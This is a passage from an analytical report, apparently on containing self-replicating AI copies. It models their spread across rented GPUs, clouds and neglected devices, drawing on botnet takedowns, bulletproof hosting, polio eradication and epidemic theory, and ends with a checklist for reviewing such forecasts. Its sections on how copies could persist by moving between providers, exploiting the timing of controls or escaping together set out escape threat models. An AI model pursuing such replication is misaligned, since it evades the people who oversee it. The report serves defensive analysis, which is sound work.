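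Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries had national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Infections fell no faster in these countries than elsewhere. With so few centres to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect, and staff in Germany said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before its centre opened. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because its authors could no longer control it. Asghari and colleagues think that was a mistake, since about 15 per cent of the addresses infected with a newer and more dangerous botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker data. (Comparing the addresses day by day gave 6 per cent.)

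Unlicensed software and the general level of computing development explained 78 per cent of the variation in peak infection between countries, after adjustment for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. At the same level of development, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their copy.

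The owners of infected machines were also hard to reach directly. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of old Windows versions, so the remaining victims were less likely than average to upgrade. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. The study therefore recommends security updates that install themselves by default, including on unlicensed copies. Fixes for neglected devices that could host AI copies are also more likely to work if the owner doesn't have to do anything.

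### A few providers with most of the infected machines

A neglected machine still gets its internet connection from a company, and that company may be easier to reach than the owner. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed 138 million addresses that contacted a spam trap between 2005 and 2008. Most spam came from infected machines, so the addresses roughly indicated where those machines were. Ten internet providers accounted for about 30 per cent of the addresses and fifty for more than half, out of somewhere between 4,000 and 100,000 providers worldwide.

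Providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in the number of infected machines on their networks, and more than tenfold within a single country, so they evidently had considerable freedom to do better under the same laws. The same thirty-four providers were among the fifty with the most infected addresses in all four years, so a defender would have had time to identify them and negotiate.

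However, providers often made very little effort. One with more than four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Even if only 1 per cent of its customers had infected machines, that would be 40,000 people, so it was reaching one in forty each month. Such low coverage may explain why national programmes had no visible effect on Conficker, while quarantine quickly cleared most Mirai infections among the customers it covered.

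Companies that rent out servers may be less concentrated than home internet providers. Van Eeten and colleagues warn that other kinds of abuse, such as "bulletproof" hosting, thrive on the weakest providers. A criminal needs only one bulletproof host, which is a company that rents out servers and ignores complaints about what customers do with them.

### How long hosting takedowns lasted

McColo is still the best-measured case of pressure on a tolerant host. Its network suppliers disconnected it in 2008 after seeing evidence of what it hosted. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that botnet controllers there were responsible for more than 75 per cent of the world's spam. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) found that spam fell in 87 per cent of the regions that sent it. But the total began rising again after two weeks and took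 four months to reach its old level. Google's researchers thought spammers were adapting by building sturdier botnets and running some below full capacity to avoid attention.

Government sanctions on another host, Stark Industries, had much less effect. The European Union sanctioned the company on 20 May 2025 for supporting Russian cyber operations, but Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) reports that Stark had started moving its Russian infrastructure to another company in April. Details of the planned sanctions leaked to the press on 8 May. Nine days after the sanctions took effect, the business reappeared as THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company. *One Step Ahead* judges the sanctions largely ineffective and argues that they needed support from other governments and from RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe.

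The move to the Netherlands eventually put the servers where police could seize them. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026) describes raids on Dutch companies suspected of keeping a sanctioned host running. The host's founding date and sanctions date match Stark's. A year after the sanctions, Dutch investigators arrested two men and took 800 servers. Seizing hardware is harder to evade than a ban on a company name, but it requires the cooperation of whoever has authority where the hardware is.

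Other hosts have changed names as easily. Aeza Group rebranded after the US Treasury sanctioned it, and the United States and Britain later sanctioned a front company called Hypercore (The Record). After the FBI seized a domain belonging to Virtualine in October 2026, the operator said that a new brand and website might take a day or less. According to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026), Virtualine had also been selling a protection plan, which promised that if police asked about a customer's server, the company would move it to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on.

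Such hosts can also replace the network identifiers that connect them to the rest of the internet. The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their identifiers in twelve months, but a host can get a new one in two to five business days, according to a joint advisory from American, British and other agencies. Still, an operator's boast that it will return in a day is weak evidence. Parts of Virtualine's network stayed online after the seizure, but its connections to other networks had dropped sharply.

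Repeating a takedown may bring smaller gains. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied two waves of police action against websites that sell attacks on other websites. The first wave cut visits to the seized domains by 80 to 90 per cent. The second wave cut traffic to the returning sites by 70 per cent, but it recovered within two weeks. These sites need much less equipment than a company renting out GPUs, so rental companies might take longer to return after a takedown.

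For AI copies, the lasting effect of a takedown depends on whether it changes K or only removes copies. If it removed 750 of the 1,000 copies on rentals and changed nothing else, the remaining 250 could return to 1,000 in about six or seven generations at a growth factor of 1.24, or somewhat later if growth slowed as the rentals filled up. That would give the defender some weeks or months to arrange something more permanent.

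### The last reservoirs of polio

The campaign against polio has had far more money and international support than any botnet clean-up, and two of the three wild types of the virus have been eradicated, but type 1 survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives a total of 48 cases in 2026 by October, 42 of them in Afghanistan. In late November Pakistan reported its tenth case of the year, and eight of the ten were in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

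In Afghanistan the main obstacle is political. The country had two cases in 2022 and six in 2023. The Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, so parents now have to bring children to mosques and other fixed sites. There were 21 cases in 2025 and twice as many by October 2026. The ban could explain the rise, although a former UNICEF official told VOA that malnutrition and poor public awareness also contribute.

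The obstacles in Pakistan vary by area. Vaccinators still cannot reach about 250,000 children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, mostly because of insecurity, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026). They can reach Karachi, but the virus still circulates there because campaigns have not been good enough. The World Health Organization (WHO) saw early signs of improvement after an audit of the Karachi programme.

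Help has worked where vaccinators could reach children. Health Policy Watch's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reports that better campaigns in eastern Afghanistan in early 2025 contributed to a fall in transmission. In the south, teams were still limited to fixed sites, and more vaccine cannot make up for a ban on house-to-house delivery. Similarly, more money for rental companies would not help if their government refused to let outsiders inspect them.

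Efforts to stop polio crossing borders have gone on much longer. WHO declared its international spread an emergency in May 2014 and has issued temporary recommendations ever since. The committee that reviews them held its 45th meeting in May 2026 (Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*). After twelve years, wild polio persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but VOA's counts for 2025 and 2026 include no wild cases anywhere else. This suggests that the rest of the world has stayed well protected, though much of that protection comes from routine vaccination there.

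WHO also treats the two countries as effectively one area of transmission, because the virus keeps crossing between them. AI copies could similarly keep moving between rental companies in neighbouring jurisdictions, so an analyst should test those companies as a pair.

### Who gains by paying for the weakest link

Economists call protection a weakest-link public good if everyone's safety depends on the least protected place. Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the idea in 1983 with an island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so nobody gains by building higher than that. The spread of AI copies is similar, because the total number of copies can grow if those on just one type of host each produce, on average, more than one new copy on hosts of that type.

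If every resident values a dry island more than the cost of a high wall, they may all build high walls, but each has to trust that the others will too. If one resident can't afford a high wall or has little to lose from a flood, the others can do better by paying for that resident's section than by raising their own.

Suppose ten rental companies could together close the niche with controls that cost each of them $260,000 a year. The controls would save each company only $50,000 a year in abuse and unpaid bills, so none would buy them without help. Outsiders would have to contribute at least $210,000 a year per company, or $2.1 million a year in total.

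Suppose also that a generation lasts a week and each copy outside the rentals costs its host's owner $100 per generation. The 327 copies on strict clouds then cost $1.7 million a year, so the strict clouds would lose money if they paid the $2.1 million alone. The 291 copies on devices cost $1.5 million a year. Together the victims lose $3.2 million a year, so they would gain by paying jointly. But the device owners are scattered and mostly unaware of the copies, so a government would probably have to pay their share.

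Richer actors therefore gain from paying weaker ones if the total losses they avoid exceed what the weaker ones need. Reaching an agreement is harder, because each cloud company would prefer the others to pay and the last rental company to sign could demand much more than $210,000. A company with good controls might also weaken them to qualify. Making payments depend on inspections and offering the same terms to companies that are already secure would reduce this temptation but cost more.

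Payment also works poorly on a host that profits from abuse. Controls would drive away the best customers of a company like Virtualine, so the compensation might have to exceed its entire criminal income. Pressure is the better choice, if anyone has the power to apply it.

The weakest-link rule describes whether growth can sustain itself, not how much harm it causes. If each of the ten companies held 100 copies that multiplied independently, securing nine companies would still leave a niche at the tenth. But the number of copies elsewhere would fall from 618 to 62, provided that the tenth company was full and could not take in copies that the others had excluded. A defender who cannot persuade every company may therefore still benefit from persuading most of them.

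### Which instruments oblige anyone to act

When an AI copy is running on rented hardware in another country, the most useful legal instrument for a defender would require someone to remove the copy by a deadline and penalise them for refusing. Few existing instruments come close to doing this.

Agreements between providers are usually voluntary. The largest Dutch internet providers, with more than 90 per cent of the market, signed a covenant to fight botnets on their networks, but van Eeten and colleagues found no data on how much the providers did. The later Conficker study, which included the Netherlands among the countries with national initiatives, found no overall benefit from these initiatives. Commercial contracts can be stronger, as McColo's disconnection shows. A large cloud or network company that sells capacity to rental companies could require them to remove AI copies promptly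 as a condition of supply.

Device security rules bind manufacturers and sellers, not people who already own insecure devices. Since April 2024 Britain has prohibited universal default passwords on most new internet-connected consumer devices. Most requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, apply from December 2027. Such rules could gradually lower the devices' entries in K, but Conficker suggests that neglected machines stay in use for years. The rules would not affect rentals. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic called for stronger security after its experiments with small models, but that recommendation is not binding.

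Rules for cloud providers have also been proposed but not made binding. The US plan to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, for example, never became a final rule.

The Convention on Cybercrime is a treaty that requires each member state to run a 24-hour contact point. These contact points can help preserve evidence and trace suspects, but the treaty sets no deadline for removing a program from a server, and neither China nor Russia is a member. Van Eeten and colleagues found no clear relation between membership and the number of infected machines after accounting for other differences. The treaty is mainly for prosecuting crime, so this result is weak evidence of how well its contact points would handle an urgent request about an AI copy.

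The diplomatic contacts between the United States and China on AI in 2026 did not set up a system for removing copies. Talks can establish whom to call, and an incident channel can carry a warning, but neither obliges the other government to shut down a copy. A warning could still save weeks, as the slow response in the Hugging Face case suggests.

A non-binding arrangement can also be useful. WHO's temporary recommendations on polio are formally only advice, but they come with published case counts, named areas of concern and a review every three months. Governments unwilling to accept a duty to remove AI copies might accept regular reporting like this, which would at least show where copies persist.

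### What spending at home still buys

Controls on strict clouds cannot close the niche, but they can make copies less likely to reach it. In the running example, ten copies that escape onto strict clouds have a 45 per cent chance of starting at least one lasting line, mostly through rentals. Halving the number of escapes lowers that chance to 26 per cent. Halving the number of new copies that each copy on a strict cloud makes on every host type instead lowers it to 21 per cent, and doing both lowers it to 11 per cent. These controls help most while the rentals are empty, because a few more arrivals make no difference once the rentals hold 1,000 copies.

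Monitoring at home can also give earlier warning of a niche elsewhere. When there are only five copies on rentals, they produce an average of one copy on strict clouds in the next generation. If arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, investigators who detect half of them have a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and those who detect nine in ten have a 59 per cent chance. Identity checks can make this warning less likely by turning copies away before anyone recognises them, so providers should record refused applications and look for patterns in them.

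Faster removal limits the damage that each arrival can do. If strict clouds halve the time a copy runs there, they also halve the number of new copies it makes. With 1,000 copies still on rentals, the number on strict clouds in each generation then falls from 327 to 267, or only 18 per cent. But because each copy runs for half as long, their total running time there falls by 59 per cent. If harm depends mainly on running time, the reduction in harm is closer to 59 per cent than to 18 per cent.

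Cloud companies that protect themselves well may have less reason to pay for protection elsewhere. If strict clouds halved the arrivals from rentals and devices, their annual losses in the earlier example would fall from $1.7 million to about $840,000, and so would the most they would pay to close the niche. The owners of unmanaged devices would still have 270 copies, down from 291. A government that wants both groups protected should therefore seek contributions from the cloud companies before they have solved most of their own problem.

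## Checking when the matrix model fails

Forecasts made with K assume that copies act independently, that free hosts are plentiful and that K stays fixed. Independence fails if copies help one another or if one event removes many of them, and these two failures have different effects.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Direction of the error | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hosts are plentiful | Copies fill the good hosts | Forecasts run too high, but a K estimated from full hosts is too low for empty ones | Growth slows although attempts on free hosts succeed as often as before |
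| Copies do not help one another | Copies pool discoveries, credentials or computing power | A K estimated from small groups is too low | Successors per copy rise with group size |
| K stays fixed | Checks, patches or models change | Either way, but too low if copies can exploit the timing | Host types take turns to surge |
| Copies survive or fail separately | One patch or takedown hits many copies | The average may be right, but survival looks too certain | Removals come in bunches |

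### Niches that fill up

Suppose a niche has *H* hosts with room for one copy each, and *N* copies are running. If copies pick hosts at random and attempts on occupied hosts fail, each copy makes *m*(1 − *N*/*H*) new ones instead of *m*. The next generation is then

*N*′ = *mN*(1 − *N*/*H*).

Growth stops when *N*/*H* reaches 1 − 1/*m*. With 1,000 hosts and an *m* of 1.20, the population grows by 19 per cent a generation at 10 copies, by 8 per cent at 100 and not at all at 167. If copies that meet an occupied host quickly try another, growth slows later and more hosts end up occupied.

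Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2022), in *Vaccinating according to the maximal endemic equilibrium achieves herd immunity*, study a disease that people can catch repeatedly and that spreads among several types of host. They prove that immunising, in each group, the share that would be infected at the plateau brings the reproduction number to exactly one. Officials would not need to estimate transmission rates first. In one of their examples, with a reproduction number of 2 and contacts that vary by age and activity, this means immunising 36 per cent of people, compared with the 50 per cent needed if everyone is equally likely to get a dose.

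The running example has 900,000 strict clouds, 50,000 rentals and 50,000 devices. At the plateau, copies occupy about 3,300 strict clouds, 10,200 rentals and 2,600 devices, or 0.4, 20 and 5 per cent of each type. Securing the same share of each type, 1.6 per cent of all hosts, would be just enough to stop growth from a small start. The shortcut works only if crowding alone keeps the population steady and investigators can count copies on every host type.

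Crowding also distorts estimates of K. In a full niche each copy replaces itself once on average, so an analyst who collects data there will get a spectral radius near one, whatever it would be if the hosts were empty. If a takedown then frees most of the hosts, growth returns to its original speed. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants infected late in a run passed the instructions to fewer than one other assistant on average, because few clean assistants remained, and cumulative infections rose roughly in a straight line. Someone who saw only that line might think infections were arriving steadily from outside.

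A local decline can have the same cause. During South Korea's whooping cough outbreak of 2024–25, some municipalities had two waves and others only one. *Delayed introduction, transmission variation and susceptible dynamics explain spatial asynchrony* attributes part of the difference to large first waves, which left too few susceptible people for a second. Unlike a recovered patient, a host becomes available again once the copy is removed, unless the owner also fixes the weakness.

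### Small niches as lasting sources

A population that starts with one copy either dies out early or grows close to the limit its hosts can support. *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (2014) shows that the time to reach any given fraction of that limit is proportional to the logarithm of the limit. At a growth factor of 1.20, a niche with ten times as many hosts therefore takes about 13 more generations to fill.

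After that, the population fluctuates around its plateau for a very long time before it dies out by chance, as *An approximation of populations on a habitat with large carrying capacity* (2023) describes. *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020) finds that the average time to extinction rises exponentially with the size of the host population when the reproduction number is above one. The next table applies the standard continuous-time version of this model to a niche with an *m* of 1.20.

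| Hosts in the niche | Copies at the plateau | Average time to extinction, in copy lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 40 | about 270 |
| 500 | about 80 | about 9,000 |
| 1,000 | about 170 | about 15 million |

A niche of 250 hosts can never hold many copies, so it would be wrong to forecast explosive growth there. But if a copy lasts a week, the population survives for about five years. If each copy also makes 0.30 new ones on other host types, the rate for rentals in the running example, the niche exports about 12 copies a generation and more than 3,000 before it dies out. An analyst who dismisses a small niche because it will soon fill up overlooks these exports, which add to the standing burden outside the niche.

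The longest times in the table hold only if copies are removed separately. With a 1 per cent chance per generation of a takedown that clears the whole niche, even the niche of 1,000 hosts would last only about 100 generations on average.

### Populations that grow only when large

Cooperation can make a subcritical K misleading, because the matrix gives every copy the same prospects however many others are running. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model copies that work together on each attempt to add more. Their growth equation is

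τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ].

Here *N* is the number of copies, τ is the length of an attempt, and *p*(*N*) is the chance that a joint attempt by all *N* succeeds. A successful attempt adds κ new copies per existing copy. During each attempt, a fraction μ of the copies is lost. The population grows when *p*(*N*) is above μ/κ. If copies work alone, their chance of success doesn't depend on *N*, so small and large populations grow or shrink at the same rate.

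To find how *p* rises with *N*, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each further step into the tree multiplies the work required, and they assume that it also solves a fixed fraction of the cases that have failed so far. If the useful work is proportional to the number of copies, then

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β),

where *p*₀ is the success rate in a test with *N*₀ copies and β measures the gain from collaboration. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size,

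*N*_crit = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's worked case, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, growth requires a 20 per cent success rate, and β is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463. The last column below converts their result into successors per copy by dividing *p*(*N*) by μ/κ.

| Copies working together | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successors per copy over its life |
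|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish in groups survived longer than isolated ones. In the worked case, a thousand copies that escaped together would probably start lasting growth, but a thousand that escaped one at a time, each dying out before the next arrived, never would.

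Tests of small groups cannot rule this out, because a population that declines at 16 copies might grow at 463 or might never grow. Extrapolating from the small tests is also unreliable. If the 10 per cent came from 100 attempts, its standard error would be 3 percentage points. The critical size would be about 1,180 if the true rate were 7 per cent, and about 176 if it were 13 per cent.

The value of β is even less certain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of writing exploits for known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the worked case, the critical size would be about 1,780 at the low end of that range and 88 at the high end. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and the test did not measure replication. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical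 problem, far more than in the published security tests.

The model's weakest assumption may be that a success adds copies in proportion to the existing population. This is reasonable if one discovery, such as a flaw shared by thousands of machines, lets every copy expand. But if a success yields one stolen account with room for ten copies, additions per copy fall as the group grows, and the population levels off.

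Coordination may also fail in large groups. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's variants, if a shared communication channel limits useful work, the critical size rises to about 550, and no population can grow if β is below about 0.026. If crowding makes large groups less effective, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and don't estimate whether current systems are near a threshold. They propose testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and repeating the tests for each new generation of models.

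Two lineages can also depend on each other. Cadotte imagines one that supplies credentials and another that supplies computing power. In his model, each lineage shrinks by 25 per cent a generation on its own, but its growth factor rises towards 1.5 as the other becomes more common. If each starts at one unit, the total grows from 2 to 128 in 15 generations, but if each starts at a quarter of a unit or less, both die out. K would not capture this growth because neither lineage produces members of the other, so there is no transfer rate to measure.

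Analysts can check for cooperation by comparing successors per copy in groups of different sizes on the same host type. If they estimate K only from isolated copies, they should state the largest group size to which it applies.

### Conditions that alternate

Changing conditions can produce growth even if every matrix is subcritical, as with the earlier pair of rules that doubled the population when they alternated. In regime A each copy on type 1 leaves two on type 2 and copies on type 2 leave none, while regime B reverses the roles. With a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

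A = [0, 0; 2, 0] and B = [0, 2; 0, 0].

Both matrices have a spectral radius of zero, but if they alternate, each generation of copies is of the type that will produce copies next.

| Generation | Regime that produced it | Copies on type 1 | Copies on type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 16 | 0 |

Applying A and then B gives BA = [4, 0; 0, 0], whose spectral radius is 4, so the growth factor per generation is √4 = 2. Averaging the two matrices doesn't reveal this growth either, because the average has a spectral radius of 1. The joint spectral radius does, because it is the largest long-run growth factor that any sequence of the matrices can produce. Vladimirov (2024), in *Joint spectral radius and forbidden products*, illustrates it with the same pair, using ones in place of the twos. He also compared sequences of up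 to eight matrices for a billion random pairs. Repeating one matrix usually gave the fastest growth, and strict alternation did so next most often. Those matrices could contain negative numbers, unlike K, but the result suggests checking short cycles first.

The effect doesn't depend on the zeros. Cadotte replaces each zero with 0.1, so every type makes some copies on every type. Either regime alone then has a spectral radius of 0.55, while alternation gives a growth factor of 2.01.

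He also gives two conditions that rule out such growth. The first is that a single set of weights can be assigned to the host types so that, under every regime, the new copies that one copy makes weigh less in total than that copy. The weighted population then falls whatever the order of the regimes. The second is that each regime lasts a minimum time. In the version with 0.1, if every regime lasts at least two generations, the population eventually shrinks by at least 19 per cent a generation on average.

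### Growth that depends on movement

Ecologists know a related effect as dispersal-induced growth, in which moving between places sustains a population that would die out in each of them. The earlier example of two rental companies that alternated between lax and strict checks was of this kind. Katriel (2021), in *Dispersal-induced growth in a time-periodic environment*, proves when it occurs in a continuous-time model:

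- The growth rates in different places must vary differently over time, and the best rate available at each moment must be positive on average.
- Conditions must change slowly enough.
- Movement must be neither too weak nor too strong.

In one example, the growth rate in each of two places alternates between 0.27 and −0.33 per unit of time, averaging −0.03, and one place's rate is high when the other's is low. The populations die out without movement and at a movement rate of 0.05. They grow at a movement rate of 0.25 but die out again at 0.9, because very fast movement exposes every individual to the average growth rate of the two places. If the growth rates in both places were constant and negative, no amount of movement could produce growth. *When can a population spreading across sink habitats persist?* (2023) extends the model to movement that varies over time or is faster in one direction.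 Katriel cites a laboratory experiment with the single-celled organism *Paramecium aurelia* that confirmed the effect.

Katriel's condition that change be slow is compatible with the minimum time in Cadotte's example because the two cases differ in whether any stage allows growth. Katriel's populations always have places where they can grow at some stage of the cycle, so a longer stage gives them more time to grow. In Cadotte's example neither regime can sustain growth, and a longer stay in either one kills the population. The analyst therefore has to check whether K is supercritical at any stage before deciding whether longer stages help or harm containment.

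Uncoordinated controls can create these conditions. In *The interplay of movement and spatiotemporal variation in transmission degrades pandemic control*, Kortessis, Simon and colleagues (2020) simulated COVID-19 in two populations of five million, each tightening and relaxing its controls in a 40-day cycle. The reproduction number in each varied between 0.14 and 1.77, and infections in an isolated population declined over the whole cycle. When the two cycles had opposite timing and only 0.5 per cent of people moved between the populations each day, the disease spread. Synchronising the controls or stopping the movement ended the spread.

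With AI copies, the same problem could arise if a takedown team visits rental companies in turn and copies keep moving to the companies it has just left. The evidence would be copy numbers that surge at one company after another while the total rises. Removing copies from all the companies at the same time might then succeed without more effort at any one company.

### Shocks that copies share

Suppose 100 copies on rentals each have a 10 per cent chance of removal this week. If the removals are independent, about 90 copies survive, and losing all 100 is practically impossible. If the whole risk comes from a single takedown that would remove every copy, there is a 90 per cent chance that all survive and a 10 per cent chance that none do. K could have the same entries in both cases.

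Repeated shocks can make a supercritical average compatible with near-certain extinction. Suppose a takedown occurs at random in one generation out of five and reduces the population to a tenth, while in every other generation the population grows by 52.5 per cent. The average growth factor is

0.8 × 1.525 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.24,

the same as in the running example. After 50 generations, 100 copies would have an expected 4.7 million descendants if hosts never ran out. But in a run with exactly ten takedowns, the population is multiplied by 1.525⁴⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.002, which leaves nothing. The huge expected number comes from rare runs with very few takedowns.

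The right test is the average of the logarithms of the growth factors. Here 0.8 × ln 1.525 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 is −0.12, so the population almost certainly dies out unless new copies escape. Cadotte gives a similar case in which the average growth factor is 1.064 but the average logarithm is negative.

The order of shocks matters too. In another of Cadotte's examples, good and bad conditions are equally likely in every generation. The population's chance of roughly tripling within two generations is one half if conditions persist and zero if they alternate. An analyst who reported only how often takedowns occur would miss this difference.

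AI copies may be unusually exposed to shared shocks, since copies of one model can share habits and weaknesses. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models how unsafe behaviour spreads between agents without copying of weights, notes that shared prompts, workloads and model versions can make failures cluster. It treats calculations that assume independence as a baseline. For example, the chance that all the lines from 100 founders die out is about 1 in 4,000 if they are independent. A 5 per cent chance of an early patch that removed every copy would raise it to at least 1 in 20.

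Correlation can also favour the copies. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) finds that outbreaks are more likely and harder to control when people who infect many others tend to infect people who do the same. If vaccination starts with those who spread least, the reproduction number can stay close to its original value until coverage is nearly sufficient. A similar pattern among AI copies would suggest that the analyst has grouped productive hosts with ordinary ones.

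Removals that share a cause cluster on the same dates. If copies disappear independently at a steady rate, the variance of the daily number of removals is about equal to its mean. A much larger variance suggests common causes, and the data then contain less information than the same number of independent removals would. For example, if one raid ended 60 copies at the same company, their lifetimes are closer to one observation than to 60.

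### A checklist for someone else's analysis

1. **Copies.** Does the analyst count only replicas that can copy themselves again, and leave out systems that merely moved?
2. **Host types.** Did the analyst define them before seeing the results? Could splitting one of them reveal a niche?
3. **Growth.** Does the conclusion rest on the spectral radius, or only on an average over all copies or a trend on one platform?
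4. **Evidence.** How many copies, and how many separate incidents, support each important entry of K? Which entries are guesses?
5. **Range.** Does the conclusion hold at the lowest and highest plausible entries, including transfers that nobody has observed?
6. **Crowding.** Were most hosts free when the data were collected? If not, how fast would copies multiply after a takedown?
7. **Group size.** What is the largest group that anyone has tested, and could more copies than that escape together?
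8. **Change.** If controls vary or copies can choose their hosts, did the analyst test sequences of matrices as well as each one alone?
9. **Shared events.** Which single patch, takedown or newly discovered flaw would affect many copies at once, and does the forecast include it?
10. **Decision.** Which plausible measurement would change the recommended action, and has anyone tried to make it?
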